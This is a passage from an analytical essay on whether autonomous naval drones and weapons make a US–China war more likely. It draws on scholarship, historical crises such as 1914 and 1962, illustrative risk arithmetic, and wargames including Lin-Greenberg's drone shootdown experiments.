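Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, doubted that this would always be true. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can discuss the stakes of a nuclear alert and learn to be cautious. Her objection is a good reply to any claim that machines can never read a signal, but it applies less to the software on a small boat today. A navy would also have to trust the model's judgement in a situation that neither the model nor any sailor had met before. People misread signals too, as American leaders did with China's warnings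 in 1950.

A captain who does not know what an armed autonomous boat will do may also keep further away from it. Johnson accepts that such uncertainty could help stability by making an adversary more careful. But this works only if the captain knows in advance that the boat may fire by itself, and a government can't easily demonstrate that before a crisis.

Uncrewed weapons can also weaken governments' deliberate signals. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a few American troops on an ally's soil deter an attack even though they could not stop one. "Bluntly, they can die", Schelling wrote, and their deaths would make it very hard for a president to stay out. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, applied this to Korea. If Congress replaced American soldiers on the border with robot sentries, South Korea might doubt that the United States would fight for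 it, because the loss of robots would not move the American public as soldiers' deaths would.

In the South China Sea, China might see an uncrewed patrol boat near a shoal where a crewed frigate used to be, and conclude that the United States cares less about the shoal. It might then take a step that it would not have risked against the frigate. This escalation would be deliberate and could happen without any malfunction. The argument is much weaker if drones accompany crewed ships, as the Pentagon says it intends. Leys thinks the drones might then make the American commitment slightly more credible by making the whole force more effective.

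### Lost links and disputed orders

Jamming can leave a craft with only the orders it had when it sailed. Leys imagines that, early in a US–China war, the United States sends a few autonomous submarines to sink any Chinese naval vessel they find. Each side then destroys much of the other's satellite network. Two weeks later, the United Nations arranges a ceasefire. One of the submarines, which can't receive the news, sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. American officials admit that they can't recall the others until they restore their satellites, and China walks out of the talks.

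Leys compares autonomous weapons that are out of contact with their government to the Japanese soldiers who kept fighting on Pacific islands long after 1945. Those soldiers could do little harm, so Japan could still promise peace and be believed. A government can't honestly make that promise if it has armed submarines it can't reach.

This scenario is about ending a war rather than starting one, though, and it depends on an order with no time limit. A navy could tell its submarines to stop attacking after three days without contact, or program the boat near the shoal to hold fire and go home as soon as it loses its link. Horowitz and colleagues caution that such measures do not always work. In 2011, for example, an American RQ-170 spy drone came down in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained its technology.

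Having boats go home whenever they lose contact also has a military disadvantage, because China can clear them from an area of sea by jamming their radios. Commanders will therefore want some boats that keep working without a link, and the Pentagon has paid for research on drones that can find and attack targets without one. In peacetime the disadvantage is small, because a boat that leaves the shoal can come back the next day. It becomes much larger once a fleet depends on the drones for protection.

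After an autonomous weapon kills people, the victims' government has to judge whether anyone ordered the attack. Leys considers a case in which a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying politicians, and Russia says that an autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned. Nobody outside Russia can check this claim. Leys suggests that it might help anyway, because leaders who want to avoid a war could justify not retaliating by saying that nobody was to blame.

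The United States could tell China that a deadly attack by one of its autonomous weapons was a malfunction, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Scharre notes a similar problem with the hotline between Moscow and Washington. If Soviet officers had phoned the Pentagon about a warning of incoming missiles, they would have learned little from an American denial, since the Americans would have denied a real attack too. Even if China believed the explanation, it could hold the United States responsible for the deaths and retaliate to protect its credibility.

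Altmann and Sauer propose a "glass box" that securely records what a weapon's sensors detected and what its operators commanded. They meant it for enforcing a treaty, but if the record survived, it could also help show that nobody had ordered the weapon to fire. In Leys's scenario for a US–China war, an American drone attacks a Chinese air-defence system, and the clash destroys both machines and their logs. Even a surviving record might not show who was really in control of the weapon. Horowitz and colleagues describe "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party hacks one country's weapon and uses it against another country to start a conflict between them.

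Doubt about whether anyone ordered an attack probably helps governments do what they already wanted to do. Leaders who want to avoid a war can accept that the weapon malfunctioned, while leaders who expect a war anyway can dismiss that explanation as a lie. The explanation is likely to calm things down in a quiet year, but it would help much less while an invasion fleet was assembling.

### Cheap craft and bolder missions

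Commanders may send uncrewed craft to places where they would hesitate to send people, because no crew is at risk. Most of the theories so far require a weapon to misfire or misread something, but this one applies even to craft that work perfectly, including unarmed ones and ones that a person steers from shore.

Leys imagines an American F-35 fighter flying with four autonomous wingmen over disputed islands. A Chinese drone comes dangerously close. One wingman's software identifies a threat to the fighter, but the wingman is too close to fire safely, so it rams the drone. Both governments complain and send more uncrewed patrols. Since nobody has died, neither is under much pressure to retaliate. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous".

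Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that autonomous weapons make low-intensity conflict between equally matched powers more likely by reducing human casualties, and that such conflict can spread into a larger war. They think better technology does not solve this, because more capable weapons make it easier to start a conflict.

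The argument resembles an older one about nuclear weapons. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability–instability paradox. Nuclear weapons make all-out war so terrible that neither side wants it, and confidence that it won't happen can make smaller fights seem safer. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* describes this pattern between India and Pakistan since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

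Uncrewed boats could also raise the risk of war. If Chinese and American leaders both believe that nobody would fight a war over an empty boat, each may feel free to ram, seize or sink the other's boats. That is safe as long as they agree on what counts as minor. But a Chinese captain might sink a boat, assuming Washington will not retaliate, when that boat is the only thing warning a crewed American ship of an approaching submarine.

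However, uncrewed boats also give an angry government something to destroy without killing anyone. A leader who has to be seen to respond might sink a drone when the only other choices would be a protest or a strike on a crewed ship. In some wargames with remotely piloted craft, players also showed restraint after losing a machine. More incidents need not mean more wars if leaders' restraint makes each incident sufficiently less likely to escalate.

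### Swarms that reward striking first

Autonomous weapons might also give leaders a good reason to attack deliberately. A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first. Altmann and Sauer think swarms would undermine that stability because they are cheap, put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, and are hard to stop when they come at a target from many directions at once.

In 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones, and fighter jets have released such drones in flight. Each drone in a swarm would carry only a tiny payload, but small explosives can wreck antennas, sensors and air intakes, or kill commanders. If Beijing feared that American swarms could blind its air defences in the first hour of a war, it would have a reason to destroy them first. Washington would know this and might want to strike even earlier.

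The theory assumes that a swarm can get close without being noticed and that its first attack would do much to decide the outcome. Small drones have little battery power, so an attacker would have to bring them near the target on a larger aircraft or ship. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that a weapon's low price does not by itself make anyone more likely to use it.

Swarms may also reduce the temptation to strike first. An aircraft carrier is an attractive target because a few missiles could destroy a large part of America's power in the region. A thousand cheap boats scattered across several harbours offer no such opportunity, because most of them would survive a surprise attack. The effect on stability would depend on how the drones are based, since crowding them onto two airfields in Japan would invite an attack that dispersing them might discourage.

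Better surveillance could also calm a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues argue that AI could sort through far more drone and satellite data than people can, giving leaders a nearly live picture of the other side's forces. Leaders who can see that no attack is coming do not have to assume the worst. If they also know that the other side can see their forces, they have less hope of pulling off a surprise attack.

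Johnson thinks surveillance is unlikely to reassure both sides, because they would need equal access to good intelligence, equal faith in it, and benign intentions. Seeing a Chinese fleet prepare to sail, for example, would not reassure anyone in Washington. Johnson is right that more information is not always calming, but these conditions seem too strict, since surveillance can prevent a war that neither side wants even if both are hostile.

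Fear of losing quickly to autonomous weapons could also push a government to escalate. In *Risky Business*, a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Horowitz warned that conventional uses of autonomy pose a potentially large risk to crisis stability, because a country that fights at machine speed can lose faster as well as win faster. A government that expects to lose within hours may put its nuclear forces on higher alert or let commanders in the field fire without asking. Horowitz sees this risk even though he doubts, more than the other writers discussed here, that states will hand control to machines.

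### Drones that follow missile submarines

The most dangerous version of the first-strike argument concerns nuclear weapons at sea. Submarines armed with nuclear missiles are hard to find, which makes them a large part of a country's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. As in the earlier example of boats that trail Chinese submarines, Beijing might fear that American undersea drones were there to prepare a first strike. It might then disperse its missiles, attack the drones or, at the extreme, feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them.

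Horowitz and colleagues think it unlikely that drones could make a disarming strike on a country's submarines work. Small drones have short-range sensors and batteries that soon run down, so a navy would need an enormous number of them to watch even part of an ocean. A drone that heard a submarine would have to report it, which is difficult under water, and then track it, possibly for hours, until something armed with a torpedo arrived. The attacker would have to do this for every submarine at nearly the same time, because a single missed submarine could destroy a city.

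China's submarines are somewhat easier to watch because they must pass through straits to bring the whole United States within range. But China's mobile land-based missiles can already reach the whole United States, so China could still retaliate if it lost its submarines.

These arguments are persuasive about what drones can do, but Chinese leaders may believe something different, and the same three authors warn that a government may take dangerous precautions against a threat that isn't real. Johnson reports that Beijing already fears its early-warning systems would miss an American first strike and has concentrated on making sure they would detect one.

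Horowitz makes an exception to his argument about control. The less confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more likely it is to accept risky uses of AI. Russia, for example, has reportedly developed Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed torpedo. American efforts to track Chinese submarines could thus weaken China's reasons for caution about automation, although China's growing arsenal should strengthen them.

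### The chain in numbers

These theories describe effects at different steps between an encounter and a war, and simple arithmetic helps show how those effects combine. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values.

Suppose crewed US and Chinese ships and aircraft have 100 close encounters a year and 1 percent of these become incidents, or one a year. If governments answer 10 percent of incidents with force and fail to contain 5 percent of those responses, there would be 0.005 uncontained exchanges a year, or one every 200 years.

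Uncrewed craft are cheaper, so suppose they have 500 encounters a year. Because they malfunction more and people treat them more roughly, 2 percent of those encounters would become incidents. Governments care less about a lost machine, so they would answer only 2 percent of the incidents with force. If containment fails 5 percent of the time, as before, there would be one exchange every 100 years on average. If machine speed raises that failure rate to 20 percent, there would be one every 25 years.

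| Illustrative case | Encounters a year | Become incidents | Draw an armed reply | Not contained | Exchanges a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 100 | 1% | 10% | 5% | 0.005 |
| Uncrewed | 500 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 0.01 |
| Uncrewed, at machine speed | 500 | 2% | 2% | 20% | 0.04 |

In the crewed case, each incident has a 0.5 percent chance of leading to an exchange. In the ordinary uncrewed case, governments handle each incident more safely and the chance is only 0.1 percent, but the total risk is twice as high because there are ten times as many incidents. At machine speed, the chance per uncrewed incident is 0.4 percent, still slightly lower than for a crewed one, but the yearly risk is eight times that of the crewed case. Governments can therefore show restraint after individual incidents even as the risk of war grows.

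Scharre similarly argues that even a very unlikely malfunction becomes almost inevitable given enough chances to occur, much as somebody wins the lottery because so many people buy tickets.

The total also depends on whether uncrewed craft replace crewed ones. If the 500 encounters are added to the original 100, the ordinary total is 0.015 exchanges a year. If they replace the original 100 completely, it is 0.01, and it would fall to the crewed level of 0.005 if governments answered only 1 percent of incidents with force.

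The average rate of armed replies combines incidents that involve only the loss of a machine with incidents that kill people. Suppose that one in 20 incidents involving uncrewed craft kills somebody, and that governments answer 30 percent of fatal incidents with force but only 0.5 percent of the others. The average is then about 2 percent, but fatal incidents account for roughly three-quarters of the armed replies. In this example, a rule that kept armed drones away from crewed ships might reduce the risk more than a large cut in the number of patrols.

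Multiplying averages also assumes that the links are independent, and in a crisis they probably aren't. Suppose one year in ten is a crisis year. In calm years, governments answer 1 percent of incidents with force and fail to contain 2 percent of the replies. In the crisis year, those shares rise to 11 and 32 percent. The averages are still 2 and 5 percent, with ten incidents every year, but the long-run risk is about 0.037 exchanges a year, nearly four times the 0.01 in the table. Almost all of that risk falls in the crisis years.

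The theories do not establish how often uncrewed craft encounter the other side's forces, or how many of those encounters end in a collision, a seizure or a shot. They also do not establish how often governments respond with force when they have lost only a machine, how much more often they do so when people have died, or whether automated weapons make an exchange of fire harder to stop.

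## Whether accidents have started wars between great powers

Past wars offer the best evidence on how often governments answer an incident with force and then fail to stop. Scholars who have searched for wars that began by accident have found almost none. The historian Geoffrey Blainey examined nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and had trouble finding one. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, conclude from Blainey's work that a military mishap can be a pretext for war but not a cause. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, objects that theories of deterrence and bargaining still rely on the idea that crises can spiral into wars nobody chose.

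This result is partly due to how "accidental war" is defined. If it means a war that nobody decided to fight, there can hardly be any, because fighting a war takes thousands of orders. Pottinger and Turpin even say that if a war followed a mishap, it would be because Beijing had decided the time was right, and it is hard to imagine an event that could prove them wrong. Kapitonenko, a scholar of international relations, considers the choice between "accidental" and "deliberate" war misleading. For the boat near the shoal, it is more useful to ask whether leaders who did not want a war have ever chosen one because of something that nobody in authority had ordered.

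### Counting wars

In "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth" (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter tested the related idea that two frightened armies may start fighting after a small incident because each expects the other to attack. If this happened often, there would be many pre-emptive wars, meaning wars that a government starts because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. Reiter found three wars between states since 1816 in which this belief was the attacker's main motive. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, lists them as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967.

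Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, used a standard database of 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997. Three wars would be less than 4 percent of that list. Lindley's best estimate is 29 percent, but it includes preventive wars, which governments start to head off threats that are not yet imminent. He counted any war in which a country satisfied with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. The data did not show how imminent the threat was, so he could not separate pre-emptive wars from preventive ones. Preventive wars probably account for most of the gap between the two estimates, and a government can plan such a war without an incident to trigger it.

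Neither count measures accidents directly, since a government could go to war over a misfire without fearing an imminent attack. Reiter's count is still relevant to the argument that swarms give an advantage to whoever strikes first, because that argument depends on leaders attacking out of fear, which they seem to have done very rarely.

But one of Reiter's three cases is the only war the United States and China have fought against each other, in Korea. The fighting between them began with a misjudgement rather than a malfunction. If any precedent deserves extra weight, it is probably this one.

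A list of wars also leaves out the crises that ended peacefully. Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* compares studying only wars to diagnosing an illness without looking at healthy people. One dataset Lindley used records about 2,300 disputes in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, or roughly 29 for every major war. That ratio is a poor guide to a clash between American and Chinese ships, because many of the disputes involved no shooting and few involved two nuclear powers. Still, governments that have begun to threaten each other usually stop well short of war.

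### The timetables of July 1914

People who fear accidental war most often cite the First World War. The historian A. J. P. Taylor called it "war by timetable". Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962) described heads of state who tried to avoid war while military schedules pushed them towards it. The comparison with autonomous weapons is tempting because software that fires by itself is a little like a mobilisation plan that nobody can stop.

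In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues debated how much of this account is right. In the main essay, the historian Marc Trachtenberg re-examines the last week of the crisis. On July 24 and 25, after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, the Russian government decided to prepare secretly for mobilisation. Germany's war plan depended on beating France before the whole Russian army was ready to fight, so each day of Russian preparation made the plan less workable. German intelligence noticed the preparations, and on July 28 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned that the military situation was getting worse from day to day.

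The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had thought the Russians were bluffing. On July 29 he learned that they had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria, and at three the next morning he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated solution. Britain began to push seriously for mediation at about the same time. Later on July 30, Russia ordered general mobilisation, which left no time for talks.

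Trachtenberg thinks it "largely correct" that this order cut short a political process that would normally have led to an agreement. But he warns against taking the argument too far, because the Russian preparations were also the reason Bethmann wanted a settlement at all.

Two critics in the same forum think Trachtenberg is too lenient towards Germany. Dale Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a small one against Serbia. If he is right, the exact order of the mobilisations is a distraction. Stephen Schuker holds that only Germany's leaders sought an excuse to strike first. Jarausch's earlier and milder account, *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969), describes Bethmann's policy as a calculated risk.

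None of these accounts involves a misfire or a stray patrol. The assassin in Sarajevo meant to kill the archduke, and the governments then made what Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, calls a linked series of decisions. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, the French president, Raymond Poincaré, kept French troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no inadvertent incident could make France look like the aggressor. Cheap uncrewed craft encourage the opposite, because commanders can send them right up to a border.

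So 1914 is weak evidence that a single shot can start a great-power war. It is better evidence that military preparations can move faster than diplomacy even when everyone follows orders. Bethmann changed his mind less than a day before the Russian order. If autonomous weapons shortened a crisis from days to hours, a leader in his position might not have time to reconsider.

### The near misses of October 1962

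The strongest evidence for taking accidents seriously comes from close calls that did not lead to war. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories of accidents against the record of America's nuclear forces, including the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning network and the crash of a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber near Thule in Greenland. One theory holds that well-designed organisations can prevent serious accidents, and its supporters cite the safety record of US aircraft carriers. The other is Perrow's theory of "normal" accidents. Sagan found far more close calls than the first theory would predict.

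Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) describes an incident from the Cuban missile crisis. When the United States raised its alert level at the start of the crisis, an Atlas intercontinental missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test launch. Crews put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base. On October 26, 1962, they launched the Atlas across the Pacific as scheduled, because nobody had cancelled the test. If Soviet intelligence had known about the warheads, it could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

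The next day, American ships dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Three officers on board had to decide whether to fire it, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

Also on October 27, a Soviet missile battery in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island had given the order without Moscow's approval. American officials did not know this, and some thought the Kremlin had ordered the attack. The Americans already had a plan to bomb a missile site if one of their planes was shot down, but President Kennedy chose to wait. The next day, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba.

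This is probably the nearest historical equivalent to an autonomous weapon killing an American. The Soviet government had not ordered the shot, but the United States could not tell, and a man had died during the worst crisis of the Cold War. Even this lethal, unauthorised attack did not start a war, which is a fair reason for optimism. But the United States did not retaliate because Kennedy was free to ignore the plan to do so. If the Air Force had retaliated automatically, American bombs would have killed Soviet soldiers that afternoon.

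Khrushchev had already begun the crisis by sending missiles to Cuba when the U-2 was shot at. But if Kennedy had ordered the strike and a war had followed, there would be a strong case that the war would not have happened without that shot, since the two leaders were a day away from a deal. There is no such case that the Revolutionary War depended on the shooting at Lexington.

Hellman likens the record of nuclear peace to a run of coin tosses that all came up tails, and argues that it matters whether the coin fell flat at once or teetered on its edge. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was a close call. Kennedy later put the odds of war at somewhere between one in three and even, though nobody can check his guess. Bennett points out that airlines and anaesthetists have learned a great deal from near misses, but that theirs are frequent and rarely caused on purpose. Nuclear crises are few and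 may be deliberate, so they may be harder to learn from.

### Incidents that governments used

On the night of July 7, 1937, Japanese troops were on exercise near the Marco Polo Bridge outside Beijing when somebody, never identified, fired. A Japanese soldier was missing from roll call, and although he soon turned up, his commanders demanded to search a nearby walled town and fighting began. Local officers agreed to a truce within days. But Tokyo sent reinforcements, the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek decided to give up no more territory, and by August the two countries were in a full-scale war that lasted eight years.

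The shots at the Marco Polo Bridge in July 1937 were the first event in the war between Japan and China. It is harder to say whether the war would have happened without them. Japan had been taking Chinese territory since 1931, so a war was likely at some point, yet neither government seems to have planned a general one for that summer. It is easier to argue that the incident was the most likely trigger, since anyone ranking the possibilities in June 1937 would have put a clash between Japan's garrison and the Chinese troops around it near the top. US and Chinese ships near a shoal are in a similar position in that they also meet routinely in a place where neither government wants to give way.

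In 1964 a report of a naval attack that probably never happened helped draw the United States deeper into the Vietnam War. North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin on August 2. Two days later, that ship and another reported a second attack, which almost certainly did not happen. Bad weather and nervous sonar operators had produced false contacts, and the commander on the scene soon cabled his doubts. President Lyndon Johnson announced air strikes that night, and within days Congress authorised him to use force.

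The Tonkin incident fits none of the three readings of "primary trigger" very well. American advisers were already taking part in the war in South Vietnam, so the incident was not the first event. It also does not look necessary, because Johnson's officials had drafted a congressional resolution months earlier, and an attack on an American base at Pleiku in February 1965 gave him another occasion for bombing. Attacks on Americans in the south were also a more likely trigger than a battle at sea. But the government did respond to a sensor error by bombing in less than a day, which is evidence against the view that leaders always use the time they have to find out what happened.

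Some incidents are staged. In September 1931, officers of Japan's army in Manchuria, acting without authorisation from Tokyo, blew up a stretch of their own railway, blamed the Chinese and seized the city of Mukden. Pottinger and Turpin cite Mukden as Blainey's rare modern example of soldiers starting a war on their own, though the soldiers acted deliberately.

Leaders who expect a war also care about who seems to have started it. In November 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt discussed how to get Japan to fire the first shot without too much danger to the United States, according to a diary entry that Jervis and colleagues quote. An uncrewed patrol boat could draw such a shot without risking a crew, but it would make a weak pretext, since few voters are likely to demand a war over a boat. A machine that killed sailors would give the side that lost them a much stronger pretext.

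Most deadly incidents never become pretexts for war. American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999 and killed three Chinese journalists. Pottinger and Turpin see no serious possibility that either this bombing or the fatal collision of 2001 could have led to war, and they expect that the same events would be no more likely to cause one today unless Beijing already wanted to fight. The National Interest's *How America and China Could Stumble to War* argues instead that "accelerants" such as the confusion of a crisis can turn a collision into a war. But in both views, a collision is much more dangerous when leaders already expect to fight.

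### How far the record applies to autonomous weapons

*Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, examines three Cold War cases and largely rejects the idea that technology by itself drives escalation that leaders could otherwise have avoided. More often, leaders have their own reasons to escalate and technology gives them the means. Talmadge studied wars already under way, so the finding bears more on how far a US–China war might go than on what would start it. Her cases also come from a period when leaders could generally decide whether to use a new weapon, and autonomy could take some of those decisions away from them.

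Talmadge's finding fits well with Blainey's main theory that wars begin when leaders are optimistic about winning quickly. This optimism is often mistaken. Lindley found that the side that started a war won 73 percent of the time in the nineteenth century but only 33 percent after 1945. If Xi Jinping started a war because he believed, rightly or wrongly, that drone swarms could take Taiwan in a week, autonomous weapons would have helped to cause the war without triggering it.

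The absence of accidental wars is weak evidence that the risk is low, because there have been so few chances for one. If there had been 30 serious crises between nuclear powers, each with a 5 percent chance of major war, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that none led to war. At 10 percent, the chance would be about one in 24. Such a record would rule out very high risks, but not risks that most people would find alarming.

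Survivorship bias is another problem, since an accidental nuclear war might have left few historians to describe it. But this problem applies only to the nuclear age. Europe's great powers fought each other many times before 1945, and many people survived to write about how those wars began.

Fear of nuclear war also gives leaders in Washington and Beijing a reason to stop a clash from escalating that the leaders of 1914 lacked. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons, and the fighting stayed limited. Pottinger and Turpin note that Mao Zedong had authorised China's part in the fighting. But the good record is partly due to leaders taking accidents seriously. Kennedy had read *The Guns of August* and told his brother that he did not want anyone to write a similar book about October 1962. Pottinger and Turpin think the fear of accidental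 war makes Washington timid, and they may be right about some patrols, but a president without that fear might have bombed the missile site.

In each of these cases, people had time to decide. A month passed between the assassination in Sarajevo and the first shells on Belgrade. Tokyo and Chiang had weeks after the shots at the bridge, Kennedy and Khrushchev had a night, and Johnson took about half a day. Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age* warns that AI could leave less time and fewer options for calming a conflict.

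Autonomy would break the historical pattern outright only if machines made the armed reply as well as the first attack, as in a flash war. If the American boat misfired once, Chinese leaders could still wait, as Kennedy did. The automated exchange would also have to do so much damage in its first minutes that stopping looked worse to leaders than continuing. The loss of an aircraft carrier might be enough, unlike the loss of a dozen empty boats.

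Autonomous weapons could also make war more likely even if people still decide whether to fight. Chinese leaders who feared a first strike by drones might feel they had to decide before anyone could establish whether the first shot was a malfunction. Blainey would not call the resulting war an accident, because leaders would have chosen it. They would have had less time to decide than Johnson had in 1964, when he bombed North Vietnam in response to an attack that almost certainly never took place.

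## Wargames, surveys and simulations of crises

In a wargame, people play officers or officials in an invented crisis. If several groups play the same crisis with only one detail changed, that detail probably explains any large difference in what they do. Researchers can't rerun a real crisis this way to learn, for example, whether Kennedy's advisers would have been calmer in October 1962 if the U-2 shot down over Cuba had carried no pilot. But wargame players know that nobody will die, so they may take more risks than they would in office.

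### The same shootdown with and without a crew

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used wargames to test whether losing a machine leads to a milder response than losing people. Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly split them into seven teams. Each team played planners at a US air headquarters and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to an attack.

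In the scenario, the United States supports Dakastan, a fictional ally that has a territorial dispute with its neighbour, Katunia, also fictional. A Katunian missile hits an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Lin-Greenberg told four teams that the aircraft was a Predator, a remotely piloted drone. The other three heard that it was a small crewed plane and that all four Americans aboard had died. The rest of the briefing was identical.

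None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed a military strike. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn Katunia. Another planned to send fighter jets with the next drone and threatened to use force if Katunia fired again. All three teams that lost a crew proposed strikes, and two also wanted to send troops into Katunia to bring back the bodies.

With only seven teams, some of this could be luck. Suppose three of the teams would have ordered strikes whichever aircraft they lost. The chance that random assignment would give exactly those three the crewed plane is one in 35, so the crew probably made a difference. The games are much weaker evidence of how often military planners would strike over the loss of a drone. Even if half of all such teams would strike, four teams would all hold back about one time in 16.

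Lin-Greenberg calls the pattern "remote-controlled restraint" and explains it partly by what governments hope to gain from retaliating. They do it to weaken an attacker or to show that attacks have consequences, and neither seems urgent after the loss of a replaceable machine. Anger also matters, because angry people want to punish someone and care less about the risks. An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew announced that "the gloves are off". Among the players who had lost a Predator, one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator", and some joked about sending Katunia the bill.

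Even so, the teams spent more time on practical arguments than on expressing anger. Those that had lost a drone worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected, partly because they thought Katunia might shoot at a crewed aircraft next. The teams that had lost a crew still tried to limit their strikes. On one of these teams, an officer who specialised in cyber operations wanted to move forces into place and wait, while an Army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of missile sites. The team agreed to strike a single site, which an American aircraft could hit without leaving friendly airspace.

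Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar scenario. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site, and on average chose milder ones after the loss of a drone. Unlike the games, the survey also distinguished between attacks that killed the crew and attacks the crew survived. Even when the pilot survived, officers favoured a harsher response than for the loss of a drone. Shooting at people may therefore provoke a harsher response even if nobody dies. For example, a Chinese missile that damaged an American frigate without killing anyone might draw a stronger reply than one that sank the patrol boat near the shoal.

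These results concern the decision to respond with force, not whether governments could contain the conflict afterward. Nobody played the opponent, an invented Central Asian state called Katunia, so no team had to deal with a counterattack. The players were Americans with military experience, many of them enlisted, rather than a president or members of China's Central Military Commission. Against China, they might have been more reluctant to strike after a deadly attack, but they might also have seen more harm in leaving the loss of a drone unanswered.

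Lin-Greenberg accepts that countries might respond more strongly to repeated attacks on drones, especially once the losses begin to stop a military from doing its job. A country with few drones would reach that point sooner. If the United States ends up with many cheap drones and few large uncrewed ships, losing two of those ships near the shoal could matter more than losing fifty small drones. Lin-Greenberg used another wargame to show that restraint can also encourage more attacks, because leaders who do not expect retaliation may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones.

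Every team in these games had the same mission, so differences in the mission's importance cannot explain why teams showed more restraint over drones. Outside the games, governments do not send drones only on missions too unimportant to fight over. Lin-Greenberg points out that China flies them over disputed waters in the East and South China Seas, where the stakes are high.

### Missions that players might not have given a pilot

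An earlier, looser exercise suggests how players can take more risks before a loss and still show restraint after it. In October 2015, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) brought together military, academic and other experts for two days. CNAS's *Game of Drones* describes 12 fictional scenarios in which two major powers, a minor power and a non-state group faced each other in pairs.

The states shot down each other's drones without hesitation and with little risk of backlash. They also flew drones over other countries' territory on missions for which they might not have risked a pilot, and joined murky conflicts they might otherwise have avoided. The teams always had drones, so it is hard to know how many of these missions they would have flown without them. But the pattern fits Leys's prediction that crises would be more frequent and less dangerous.

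Some teams tried to intercept a drone and escort it away, as fighter pilots do with crewed aircraft. This worked less well because they did not know how to contact the drone's operator. A Chinese captain near the shoal would have the same difficulty if nobody answered the patrol boat's radio. CNAS later examined the problem in a game with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Breaking Defense reported that the experts in that game concluded the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft even if China refused to.

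Players in the 2015 game also thought that sending a drone could suggest hesitation. In a maritime dispute, one team preferred a crewed patrol plane because an opponent who moved against it would more clearly be the aggressor. This gives some support to Schelling's argument that troops deter attacks because they can die.

The public might also accept a war more easily if machines did the fighting. Lin-Greenberg cites surveys in which Americans were more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. But people can prefer drones to crewed aircraft for a given mission without supporting a war they would otherwise oppose. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, tested in Russia whether using robots would increase support for war. Robots made no significant difference to public support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario,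 and moral arguments had the most influence.

The dissertation also includes a mathematical model of a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting or increasing the political benefits, though none of these effects is guaranteed. If the model is right, autonomous weapons could make an invasion of Taiwan more tempting to leaders without increasing public support for one. Such a war would begin with a deliberate decision rather than a response to an incident at sea.

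### A crisis in which software gave orders

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which machines helped to decide what to attack, whereas in Lin-Greenberg's games they were only targets. The game is set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea have all deployed many autonomous systems. China left many battlefield decisions to software, including a central AI adviser called Laoshi, but still had many crewed vessels. The United States and Japan left more decisions to people and sent more machines to the front.

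The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, published an account of the moves. China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, but the carrier was so old-fashioned that the attack made little difference. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkakus, islands that Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fire without human approval, and China watched but took no action.

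China next tried a blockade. Its AI sent one destroyer to close one Japanese port, which bewildered the Americans, and the blockade failed. China then turned to its submarines, and used AI and drones to keep Japanese merchant ships in port. The first vessel to sink in this phase was an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

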